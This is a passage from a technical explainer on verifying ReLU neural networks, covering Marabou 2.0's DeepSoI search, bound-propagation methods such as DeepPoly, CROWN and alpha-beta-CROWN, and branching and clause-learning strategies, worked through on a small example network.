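Here f − b is the distance from the active phase, where f = b, and f is the distance from the inactive phase, where f = 0. With b = 0.5 and f = 0.6, the cost is min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.1. The relaxation keeps both terms nonnegative, so the cost is never negative and is zero exactly when the ReLU is in one of its phases. The total cost is the sum over all open ReLUs. An assignment that satisfies the relaxation and has a total cost of zero is therefore a genuine counterexample.

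A case split forces one of these two terms to zero, whereas the cost function measures the distance to the closer phase without forcing either term to zero. The same approach works for other piecewise-linear functions. For y = max(x₁, x₂), the natural cost is min(y − x₁, y − x₂), which equals 1 when x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and y = 6. Marabou 2.0 implements DeepSoI for all the piecewise-linear activation functions it supports.

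### Why a linear-programming solver cannot minimise it directly

A function is *convex* if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Convex functions are comparatively easy to minimise, because any point lower than all its neighbours is the lowest of all.

The cost of a ReLU is not convex. The valid pairs (b, f) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both have cost 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), has cost 0.5. The cost is *concave*, meaning that its graph bulges upwards, because it is the minimum of two linear functions. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the total cost has its low points at the edges of the region, often far apart, with higher values between them.

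Query A also has a plateau. For any x between −0.2 and 0, the minimum objective value is 0.4, reached at f1 = 0.4. Small changes to x within this range don't change that minimum, so a method that followed the slope would have no direction to move in.

The way round this is to choose one of the two terms for each ReLU in advance. The total is then an ordinary linear function, which simplex can minimise over the relaxation. Wu and colleagues call each such choice a *phase pattern*. With n open ReLUs there are 2ⁿ patterns, and the minimum of the true cost is the smallest of their minima. The example network has four:

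| Term for the first ReLU | Term for the second ReLU | Minimum on query A | Minimum on query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (inactive) | f2 (inactive) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| f1 (inactive) | f2 − b2 (active) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| f1 − b1 (active) | f2 (inactive) | 0 | 0.1 |
| f1 − b1 (active) | f2 − b2 (active) | 0 | 0.1 |

On query A, the minimum is 0, which any real solution attains. On query B, it is 0.1. The relaxation allows outputs of 0.6 for any x between 0.2 and 0.6, so it cannot prove query B UNSAT by itself. To reach 0.6 at x = 0.5, however, f1 has to be 0.6 while b1 is 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The gap is larger for smaller x, and for larger x the second neuron lowers the output, so f1 has to compensate. No assignment in the relaxation gives a value below 0.1, so query B is UNSAT.

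This resembles the brute-force table from the first section, which has one linear program per combination of phases, but a pattern here only determines what the solver minimises and adds no constraints. The solver can therefore minimise the distance to a wrong phase, and the size of the minimum still indicates how promising the pattern is. In the brute-force table, a wrong combination just returns "no solution".

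### The stochastic search

DeepSoI works in two stages:

1. It asks the linear-programming solver for any assignment that satisfies the relaxation. If there is none, the subquery is UNSAT. If the assignment happens to satisfy every ReLU, the query is SAT.
2. Otherwise, it takes the phase pattern that matches the signs of the b variables in this assignment and minimises the corresponding linear function. It then moves from pattern to pattern in search of a minimum of zero.

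To move, it picks an open ReLU at random, switches that ReLU to its other term and minimises again. If the new minimum c′ is no higher than the old minimum c, it adopts the new pattern. If c′ is higher, it still adopts the pattern with probability e^(−β·(c′ − c)), where β is 10 in the experiments. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard search method. Occasionally accepting a higher minimum lets the search leave a pattern that is better than all its neighbours but doesn't give a satisfying assignment.

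Suppose that on query A the first stage returns x = −0.1, f1 = 0.4 and f2 = 0, which the relaxation allows. Both b variables are negative, so DeepSoI starts with the pattern "inactive, inactive", whose minimum is 0.4. If it switches the first ReLU, the minimum falls to 0 and it has found a counterexample. If it switches the second, the minimum rises to 0.5, and it adopts the new pattern with probability e^(−1), or about 37%. Whether or not it adopts that pattern, switching the first ReLU next brings the minimum to 0.

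On query B, the relaxation forces x to be at least 0.2, so the search starts with the first ReLU active, where the minimum is 0.1. Switching the second ReLU leaves the minimum unchanged. Switching the first raises it to 0.6, and DeepSoI accepts that switch less than 1% of the time.

The search stops when it has found a minimum of zero, tried every pattern or rejected a set number of proposals, two by default. If it reaches that limit, DeepSoI returns "unknown" and Marabou splits on a ReLU, usually one whose switches have changed the cost a lot. The procedure then restarts in each subquery.

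Each switch changes the function to be minimised but not the linear constraints, so simplex can continue from its last assignment instead of starting over. Marabou can use either its own simplex engine or Gurobi for this step. Because the search is random, Marabou also offers a *portfolio mode*, in which several processors work on the same query with different random seeds.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

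In the Marabou 2.0 paper, Wu and colleagues write that DeepSoI "provably converges to a satisfying assignment (if it exists)". The theorem behind this claim, from the 2022 paper, assumes no limit on rejections. It states that the probability that the search has visited any given phase pattern approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. If a query is SAT, at least one pattern has a minimum of zero, so an unlimited search will almost surely find one.

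The proof uses only two facts, that the number of patterns is finite and that the search can get from any pattern to any other with positive probability. A program that chose each pattern by tossing coins would therefore have the same guarantee. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, as Wu and colleagues state. It does not apply to DeepSoI as Marabou runs it, because the search stops after two rejections.

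The Metropolis rule makes the search favor patterns with lower minimums. In the long run, the search visits each pattern in proportion to e^(−β·c), where c is the pattern's minimum. If it didn't stop at the first success on query A, it would spend about 99% of its time on the two patterns with a minimum of zero, compared with half if it used coin tosses. The preference still doesn't limit how long the search may take to reach such patterns in a large network.

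The guarantee is of almost no use for UNSAT queries. To prove this way that no solution exists, DeepSoI would have to minimise every pattern, and the smallest network in the paper's tests has 512 ReLUs, which allow up to 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) patterns. Marabou is complete because the case splits around DeepSoI eventually fix every phase.

Reluplex has no comparable guarantee, even in the limit, because its repairs can cycle until a split stops them. But Marabou runs both procedures inside the same kind of search tree, which makes both complete in practice, so the case for DeepSoI depends on measurements.

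### Experiments

Wu and colleagues posed 990 queries, 90 for each of 11 networks with between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs. Three networks classify handwritten digits, three classify small colour photographs and two classify German traffic signs. The other three use a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. Most queries concern robustness to small pixel changes, but the traffic sign queries concern haze. Each query had one processor thread, 8 GB of memory and one hour.

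| Method | Queries solved (of 990) |
|---|---|
| Reluplex, as implemented in Marabou | 263 |
| Case splits with a plain linear program at each step | 463 |
| ERAN, the better of two configurations | 663 |
| Mixed-integer programming with Gurobi | 673 |
| DeepSoI, same splitting rule as the plain linear program | 711 |
| DeepSoI with greedy search, splitting by effect on the cost | 721 |
| DeepSoI with Metropolis search, splitting by effect on the cost | 730 |

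The cleanest comparison is between the plain linear program, which solved 463 queries, and DeepSoI, which solved 711. Both configurations start from the same bounds on every neuron, call the same linear-programming solver and choose their splits by the same rule, so the 248 additional queries are due to the cost function. The gain varies widely between networks. On one of the taxiing networks, the number of solved queries rose from 2 to 70 out of 90. On the smaller traffic-sign network, the plain linear program solved all 90 and DeepSoI solved 89.

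The last three rows suggest that the cost function matters much more than the details of the search. The greedy variant moves to a lower-cost neighbouring pattern if there is one and to a random neighbour otherwise. It solved only nine fewer queries than the Metropolis version, and it took about a third less time in total on the ones it solved.

The gap between DeepSoI and Reluplex is larger still. DeepSoI solved at least as many queries as Reluplex on every network, and Reluplex solved none on three of the eleven. Part of this gap may come from the linear-programming engine, since DeepSoI could call Gurobi, whereas Reluplex has to repair ReLUs inside a simplex tableau. But even the plain linear program, which does not repair ReLUs, solved 200 more queries than Reluplex.

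DeepSoI's advantage over other tools is smaller and depends on the network. Mixed-integer programming, which represents each phase as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the whole search to Gurobi, solved slightly more queries than the best DeepSoI configuration on four of the networks. ERAN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with Gurobi, did better on three, and it was ahead overall when the time limit was under 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that on easy queries, where quick splitting would be enough, DeepSoI spends too long examining each subquery. They left out the leading verifiers that run on graphics processors because their own prototype does not run on them, and they do not claim to beat every other solver.

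Like DeepSoI, PeregriNN adds an objective to the linear program, but its objective only approximates the violation of the ReLUs, so the point that minimizes it may not be a real counterexample. In the DeepSoI paper's experiments on the three digit-recognition networks, PeregriNN solved 121 of 270 queries and DeepSoI solved 136.

Most of the digit and photograph queries tested a randomly chosen wrong label. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the label that had the second-highest score, which is normally the easiest wrong label to make the network choose. The methods ranked in the same order, with DeepSoI solving 307 of 540 queries, mixed-integer programming 270 and the plain linear program 153.

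### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable queries

DeepSoI is designed to find solutions, and most of its advantage is on satisfiable queries. Two DeepSoI configurations running in parallel solved 742 queries, while ERAN with two threads solved 673. The two tools performed about equally on unsatisfiable queries, and each solved a few that the other did not.

Using a verifier to find counterexamples wastes computation if a fast attack algorithm can find the same ones. To test whether DeepSoI could do better than such attacks, Wu and colleagues first used AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attack methods, to find the smallest pixel change it could that altered an image's label. They then used DeepSoI to search for a smaller change, lowering the limit by 2% at a time until it proved that none existed or had spent 30 minutes. Across 40 images and three digit-recognition networks, DeepSoI found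 a smaller change than AutoAttack in 53% of cases, with an average reduction of 26% and a maximum of 58%. It also improved 85% of the results from the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly looks for the smallest change, but by a median of only 6%. Relying on the attacks alone would therefore have overestimated the robustness of these networks.

DeepSoI's search can speed up the proof even when a query is unsatisfiable. While simplex minimises one pattern after another, it derives tighter bounds on the neurons, and these remain valid for the rest of the subquery. Wu and colleagues varied the limit on rejected proposals from one to six on 360 queries, using Marabou's own simplex engine, which keeps such bounds. A higher limit means more work at each point of the search tree, but on the unsatisfiable queries that every setting solved, raising the limit from one to three cut the average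 number of subqueries from 12,948 to 6,122 and the average time from 98 to 84 seconds. With a limit of six, the time rose to 188 seconds, because the extra searching took more time than the bounds saved. The number of solved satisfiable queries rose from 192 at a limit of one to 207 at a limit of six. All these runs began with a separate pass that tightened the bounds on every neuron, so simplex was finding bounds that this pass had missed.

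## Tightening the bounds on each neuron

Marabou computes bounds directly, before the search and again at every point of the search tree, in addition to the bounds that simplex derives as a by-product. A bound is a lower limit l or an upper limit u that holds for every input the current subquery allows.

Bounds save work in two ways. First, they can fix a ReLU's phase, so the solver never has to split on it. If l ≥ 0 for the ReLU's input, the ReLU is always active and the solver can replace it with f = b. If u ≤ 0, the solver can set f = 0. Second, if the upper bound on an output is lower than the output property requires, the subquery is UNSAT, no matter how many ReLU phases are undecided. Query B requires y ≥ 0.6, so any method that proves y < 0.6 shows that it is UNSAT.

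Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a ReLU *stable* if its bounds fix its phase and *unstable* if they don't. They checked the robustness of several digit classifiers to pixel changes of up to 0.1, with these averages per image:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
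| Small convolutional | on adversarial images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | certified, by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Certified training minimises a proven limit on the network's worst-case error. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took 39 times as long. The smallest network was the slowest. More than half of its ReLUs were unstable, and the bounds ruled out none of the nine wrong labels in advance, compared with three to seven for each of the other three networks.

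### Interval propagation

The cheapest method computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of every variable with a positive weight and the lower bound of every variable with a negative weight. The lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). For the example network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1:

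- b1 lies between −1 and 1, so f1 lies between 0 and 1.
- b2 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so f2 lies between 0 and 0.5.
- y = f1 − 2·f2 lies between 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and 1 − 2·0 = 1.

The true range of y is 0 to 0.5. The upper bound of 1 combines f1 = 1 with f2 = 0, but no input produces both, because the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x ≤ 0.5.

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It gives exact bounds on the pre-activation values of the first hidden layer when the input region is a box, because the network's inputs can then vary independently. From the second layer on, it ignores that neurons share inputs, and the errors accumulate.

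### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

Symbolic methods keep track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of a number. Marabou's default analysis is a symbolic method with two names, because two papers published within months of each other describe nearly the same method for ReLUs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) calls it DeepPoly, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) calls it CROWN.

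An unstable ReLU has l < 0 < u. Between l and u, its graph starts at (l, 0), runs along the axis to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so the straight line between its two end points never falls below it. That line has slope u/(u − l) and passes through (l, 0), which gives the upper bound:

- f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

We can check this algebraically. For b ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. For b ≥ 0, we need b(u − l) ≤ u(b − l). Subtracting b·u from both sides leaves b·(−l) ≤ u·(−l), which holds because −l is positive and b ≤ u.

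In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for b1, so f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b2, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so f2 ≤ 0.5·(b2 + 1.5)/2 = (x + 1)/4.

The line λ·b is a lower bound on f for any slope λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, so the slope is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. CROWN follows the same rule except when u = −l, where it chooses 1. Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but if a weighted sum has p terms with positive weights and two lower lines each, there are 2ᵖ ways to combine them.

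To find an upper bound on y, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each f that has a positive weight with its upper line and each f that has a negative weight with its lower line, and repeats this through earlier layers until only network inputs remain. This is called *back-substitution*. With slope λ for f2, it gives:

- y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2λ(x − 0.5)

For f2, u = 0.5 is smaller than −l = 1.5, so the rule gives λ = 0. The upper bound is then (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1, so DeepPoly's bound is no tighter here than the interval bound. With λ = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.75 for every x. This slope is best because the bound is 1 − λ for smaller slopes and 3λ for larger ones, so λ = 1 would give 3.

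The rule misses the best slope because it uses only the shape of one ReLU and doesn't account for how y depends on that ReLU. An older method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). For f2 this happens to be exactly 1/4. On larger networks the newer rule usually does better. On two networks with several thousand neurons each, Zhang and colleagues could certify robustness to changes 19% to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin.

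Back-substitution tightens bounds more when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Singh and colleagues use a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, whose first hidden layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each is at most 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4, although the true maximum is 2. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and bounds the sum by x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

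The same cancellation matters when comparing two outputs. Later in that network, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. Back-substituting the first output minus the second gives a lower bound of 1, so the first is always larger.

For a network with L layers of n neurons, bounding one neuron takes time proportional to L·n², and bounding all of them takes time proportional to L²·n³. Doubling the width makes bounding all the neurons take eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues certified a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A verifier can stop the substitution at an earlier layer and use the numerical bounds stored there, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

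### The triangle relaxation as a linear program

The triangle relaxation, which DeepSoI also uses, keeps the upper line and both lower lines, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. In the plane of b and f, these three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. The verifier finds the largest possible y by giving all the constraints to a linear-programming solver instead of substituting expressions.

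In the example, the solver can set f2 = 0 as long as x ≤ 0.5, so y can be as large as (x + 1)/2. Beyond x = 0.5, the constraint f2 ≥ x − 0.5 limits y to at most 1.5 − 1.5x. The maximum of y is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5.

This equals the result for the best slope because the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on an earlier proof of this correspondence. The best slopes therefore give the same bound as the solver, provided both methods start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

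The bound is still above 0.5 because the relaxation treats each ReLU separately. At x = 0.5, it allows f1 = 0.75, although the first neuron actually outputs 0.5.

Tightening every hidden neuron this way takes up to two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, or up to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on small networks, solving a linear program for each neuron was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

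### Exact bounds by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

- f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b
- f ≤ u·z
- f ≤ b − l·(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last constraint becomes f ≤ b, so f = b and the ReLU is active. If z = 0, the second line forces f = 0. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two constraints gives f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle.

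Maximising y with two such variables gives 0.5, the true maximum, and so refutes query B. But the solver itself searches through cases to find this maximum, so computing the exact bound on a single neuron can take exponential time. Tjeng and colleagues use mixed-integer programming for the final query and only faster methods for the bounds. They start with intervals and solve linear programs only for ReLUs that are still unstable. On the first network in the table above, this cut the average time to compute bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image.

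The values of l and u also affect how fast the final query runs, because they appear in its constraints. Some earlier verifiers used bounds of equal size, l = −M and u = M. When Tjeng and colleagues did this on the same network, the average total time rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

Relaxations can be very loose on networks not trained for tight bounds. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest pixel change that alters a digit's label and compared it with what relaxation-based methods could certify. When they measured changes by the largest difference in any pixel, the best certified limit was less than half the exact value.

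### Splitting query B once

None of the relaxations proves y < 0.6, so a solver that uses them has to split query B. Suppose it splits on the first ReLU. In the active case, f1 = x and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The lower bound of b2 rises from −1.5 to −0.5, and the upper bound on y becomes:

- y ≤ x − 2λ(x − 0.5)

With λ = 1/2, the terms in x cancel again and y ≤ 0.5. The linear program gives the same result. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0, so b2 ≤ −0.5. The second ReLU is then inactive too, and y = 0.

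| Method | Range of y before the split | Upper bound, first ReLU active | Upper bound, first ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN, slope 0 or 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Triangle relaxation, linear program | −0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both cases are below 0.6, so one split proves query B UNSAT. DeepPoly alone would not prove the active case UNSAT, because slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of 1. Marabou still would, because DeepSoI starts each subquery by checking whether the triangle relaxation has a solution.

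The choice of which neuron to fix also matters, and solvers have rules for making it. Here, fixing the first ReLU as inactive also settled the second. In early experiments with Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

### Marabou's network-level reasoner

Back-substitution requires information about which neurons feed which, but a Marabou query contains only equations, bounds and activation constraints. The *network-level reasoner* recovers the layers from these. In the example, x is the input. The equations x − b1 = 0 and x − b2 = 0.5 each contain one variable that isn't yet in a layer, so b1 and b2 form the next layer. The two ReLU constraints then give f1 and f2, and the last equation gives y. The reasoner stores a graph of the layers, with the weights of each layer and a map from neurons to the query's variables.

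Because the structure comes from the constraints, users who build a query by hand still benefit from these analyses. For instance, Wu and colleagues report that in the robot-loop queries, the reasoner can treat the linked copies as one long network from the first state to the last. If Marabou cannot find a layered structure, it continues without one.

The reasoner offers seven analyses:

| Analysis | Method | Cost |
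|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | intervals, layer by layer | about two runs of the network |
| Symbolic propagation | linear expressions in the network's inputs, carried forwards | roughly a few runs of the network per input variable |
| DeepPoly/CROWN (default) | back-substitution from every neuron | proportional to L²·n³ |
| Linear-programming tightening | triangle relaxation | up to two linear programs per neuron |
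| Forward-backward analysis | alternating passes from the inputs and from the output property | repeated passes, with linear programs |
| Mixed-integer tightening | exact phases | up to two mixed-integer programs per neuron, each exponential in the worst case |
| Iterative propagation | repeated attempts to fix the phases of single neurons | several rounds of solver calls |

Wu and colleagues state that all the methods except the first can run in parallel and that the last four need an external linear-programming solver. The other entries in the cost column follow from how the methods work.

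Marabou reruns the chosen analysis with the latest bounds whenever the search reaches a new state, and passes any tighter bounds back to the search. For example, in the active case of query B, the triangle for the second ReLU shrinks once b2 ≥ −0.5, and the largest f2 it allows at b2 = 0 falls from 0.375 to 0.25. In a deeper network, that improvement would carry over to every later layer.

Isac notes in his tutorial that bound propagation removes phases and detects UNSAT cases early but introduces incompleteness. Bound propagation is incomplete when used alone as a verifier, since a bound of 0.75 leaves query B undecided. This incompleteness does no harm inside Marabou's search tree, because the solver can always split again.

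### Propagating backwards from the output

The calculations so far run from the input to the output and use the output property only at the end. Marabou's preprocessor also propagates bounds through all the constraints in every direction, and repeats this before the search begins. On query B, that is enough to avoid the split:

1. Since f1 = y + 2·f2, y ≥ 0.6 and f2 ≥ 0, f1 must be at least 0.6. The first ReLU is therefore active, and x ≥ 0.6.
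2. Then b2 ≥ 0.1, so the second ReLU is active too, and f2 ≥ 0.1.
3. This raises the lower bound of f1 to 0.8, so x ≥ 0.8 and f2 ≥ 0.3.
4. Now f1 must be at least 1.2, but it cannot exceed 1. The query is UNSAT.

These bounds have the same values that Reluplex assigned during its repairs on query B. Each bound holds for every solution, whereas the repairs only changed an assignment and so proved nothing.

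The shortcut works because so few neurons contribute to y. In a wide layer, hundreds of neurons could contribute to the required output, so the output property rarely forces any one to be active. Wu and colleagues report that this pass could become a bottleneck in the first version of Marabou, and that a better data structure has made it about 60 times faster.

### Optimised slopes in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 verification competition, relies on bound propagation for nearly all of its work. The α stands for the lower slopes, written λ above. Instead of fixing each slope at 0 or 1, the verifier treats it as an adjustable number and improves it by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks.

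In the example, the bound on y is 1 − λ for slopes λ below 1/4. Its derivative is −1, so raising λ lowers the bound. If λ starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.05, it reaches 1/4 after five steps, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.75. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness. Xu and colleagues found that optimizing the slope this way was one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

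Optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program. A linear-programming verifier first needs bounds on all the hidden neurons to build the triangles, and these stay fixed while it optimises the output. Gradient descent can improve the hidden-neuron bounds at the same time as the output bound.

Suppose the example network continues with a third ReLU, whose input is c = y − 0.25 and whose output is g:

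- With slopes of 0 or 1, y lies between −1 and 1, so c lies between −1.25 and 0.75. The upper edge of the triangle is g ≤ 0.375·(c + 1.25). A linear program built on it knows that y ≤ 0.75, hence c ≤ 0.5, and returns g ≤ 0.66.
- With the best slopes, y lies between −0.5 and 0.75, so c lies between −0.75 and 0.5. The upper edge is now g ≤ 0.4·(c + 0.75), and back-substitution gives g ≤ 0.5.

The true maximum of g is 0.25. A verifier could also get a bound of 0.5 by first solving linear programs for the bounds on y. But Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that solving linear programs for each neuron takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers use faster methods.

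### Split constraints

A split adds a condition such as b1 ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation uses this condition to replace the ReLU with a linear function but does not otherwise restrict the inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that, because of this, a verifier that only splits ReLUs and propagates bounds is incomplete, meaning it can fix every ReLU's phase and still have no answer.

The impossible fourth row of the example's table of phases, with the first ReLU inactive and the second active, shows the problem. There f1 = 0 and f2 = x − 0.5, so y = 1 − 2x. Over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, this reaches 3, far above 0.6, and there is nothing left to split. Yet no input satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. (Marabou would notice at once, because b1 is x itself. In a deeper network, each condition involves many inputs, and the conflict is harder to see.)

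To fix this, Xu and colleagues fell back on linear programming, which does take the conditions into account, but only when the number of unsolved subqueries reached 12,000. They proved that using it to check the impossible leaves restores completeness.

Later versions include the conditions in the bound itself, through multipliers that the β in the verifier's name refers to. In the impossible case, x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. Adding non-negative multiples of these two expressions can only raise the right-hand side, so for any μ, τ ≥ 0:

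- y ≤ 1 − 2x + μ(x − 0.5) + τ(−x)

With μ = 2 and τ = 0, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0, which is enough to close the case. They also cancel with μ = 2 + τ, which gives a bound of −τ/2. Increasing τ lowers this bound without limit, which is possible only because the case contains no inputs. Zhou and colleagues give the general formula, in which each split neuron has its own multiplier. Gradient descent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes, and again every permitted value gives a valid bound.

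### Graphics processors

A graphics processor performs thousands of simple operations at once, as long as they follow the same pattern. Back-substitution consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and their sequence is the same for every subquery of a network, with only the bounds, slopes and multipliers differing. Xu and colleagues could therefore process 200 or 400 subqueries together.

Simplex doesn't fit this pattern. It chooses which variables to exchange in each pivot based on the result of the previous one, so the pivots have to happen one after another. Two subqueries also soon need different pivots, so a processor cannot run them in lockstep.

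Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR, which uses the same basic rule for choosing splits but solves linear programs. On the easiest group of queries, about a small classifier of colour photographs, neither verifier ran out of time. BaBSR took 523 seconds on average to process 585 subqueries, or about 0.9 seconds each. The new verifier processed 2,589 subqueries at about 5 milliseconds each, but it took only 12 seconds on average, making it 44 times as fast. On a deeper network, BaBSR exceeded the one-hour limit on 54% of queries, compared with 1.6% for the new verifier.

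Bound propagation without search scales much further. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) reports proving robustness for a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. But when the resulting bounds are too loose, the query stays undecided.

Marabou 2.0 runs on CPUs. Its developers plan to add GPU support to the network-level reasoner, which would speed up matrix operations but leave the simplex engine on the CPU.

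## Splitting into cases and learning from failed ones

When neither the bounds nor DeepSoI settles a subquery, Marabou splits it. Repeated splits form a search tree whose root is the original query. The children of each node together cover every input that the node allows. Marabou reports SAT as soon as one node yields a real counterexample, and UNSAT once it has refuted every leaf. When it leaves a refuted branch, it restores the bounds and phases it saved before the split.

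A solver can keep the tree small by choosing its splits well and by not refuting the same thing twice.

### Phases and input ranges

A phase split creates one subquery in which a chosen ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive. An input split divides the range of one input, usually in half. This narrows the bounds of every neuron that depends on that input, which may fix several phases at once. In the example network, halving −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 gives the same two cases as splitting on the first ReLU, because b1 = x.

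Input splits work well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of a digit image gives about 10²³⁶. Halving only one pixel's range hardly changes any neuron's bounds. Wu and colleagues report that when Marabou 2.0 divides a query among several processors, it therefore splits input ranges by default only if there are at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on phases.

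### Choosing a neuron

Reluplex splits on ReLUs that needed too many repairs, while Marabou 2.0 normally splits on the neuron with the largest effect on the sum of infeasibilities. On query B, that neuron is the first ReLU.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, proposed a cheaper rule that needs only the bounds l and u of a ReLU's input. They define the *polarity* of an undecided ReLU as:

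- p = (l + u)/(u − l)

Polarity lies between −1 and 1. When it is near 1, almost the whole range belongs to the active phase, so the inactive case is probably easy and the active case nearly as hard as before. When it is near 0, the two cases are more likely to be equally hard. In the example network, b1 has polarity 0 and b2 has polarity −0.5, so this rule also picks the first ReLU.

Balance between subqueries matters most when processors share the work. Suppose one split produces subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces two that take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two processors finish after 300 seconds in the first case and 160 in the second. The rule considers only the first 5% of undecided ReLUs, counted from the input, because fixing an early neuron can tighten the bounds of many later ones.

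Polarity can also decide which case to try first. The solver starts with the phase that covers more of the range, since a solution is more likely to be there. In the 2020 experiments, this raised the number of solved queries from 559 to 566 out of 680.

BaBSR, the rule from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, estimates how much each split would tighten the bound on the output. It reuses quantities from bound propagation, so scoring all the neurons takes little computation. A successor, filtered smart branching, tentatively splits on candidate neurons and quickly bounds the resulting cases. These are all heuristics, and none guarantees a small tree. On query B the choice doesn't matter, because one split on either ReLU is enough.

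### Learning from a refuted case

A poor choice of neuron can make the solver repeat work. Suppose the example network gets a second input w between −1 and 1 and a third hidden neuron:

- f3 = ReLU(w)
- y = f1 − 2·f2 + 0.05·f3

The output now reaches at most 0.55, at x = 0.5 and w = 1, so the output property y ≥ 0.6 is still UNSAT. Marabou's preprocessing would settle such a small query, but suppose a solver skips it and splits on the third ReLU first. It then has to split on the first ReLU in both branches:

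| Third ReLU | First ReLU | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0.55 |
| active | inactive | 0.05 |
| inactive | active | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 |

Splitting on the third ReLU doubles the number of leaves, even though its phase is irrelevant. If the solver split on ten such neurons first, it would refute the same two cases 1,024 times each.

*Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), a standard technique in SAT solvers, avoids this repetition. After refuting a case, the solver looks for the phases that the refutation actually used. In the first row of the table, let a1 = f1 − b1 and a2 = f2 − b2, as in Marabou's encoding. Substituting x + a1 for f1 and x − 0.5 + a2 for one of the two copies of f2 gives:

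- y = 0.5 + a1 − a2 − f2 + 0.05·f3

The bound y ≤ 0.55 follows from a1 ≤ 0, a2 ≥ 0, f2 ≥ 0 and f3 ≤ 1. Only a1 ≤ 0 comes from a split, the one that made the first ReLU active. The other bounds held before any split, including f3 ≤ 1, which follows from w ≤ 1. The solver can therefore learn the *conflict clause* "the first ReLU is inactive", which holds throughout the search tree.

Since the clause doesn't mention the third ReLU, the solver can undo that split and return to the root, where the clause forces the first ReLU to be inactive. Then y ≤ 0.05, again regardless of the third ReLU, so the solver proves the query UNSAT after two refutations instead of four. It would still need only two if it had first split on ten irrelevant neurons.

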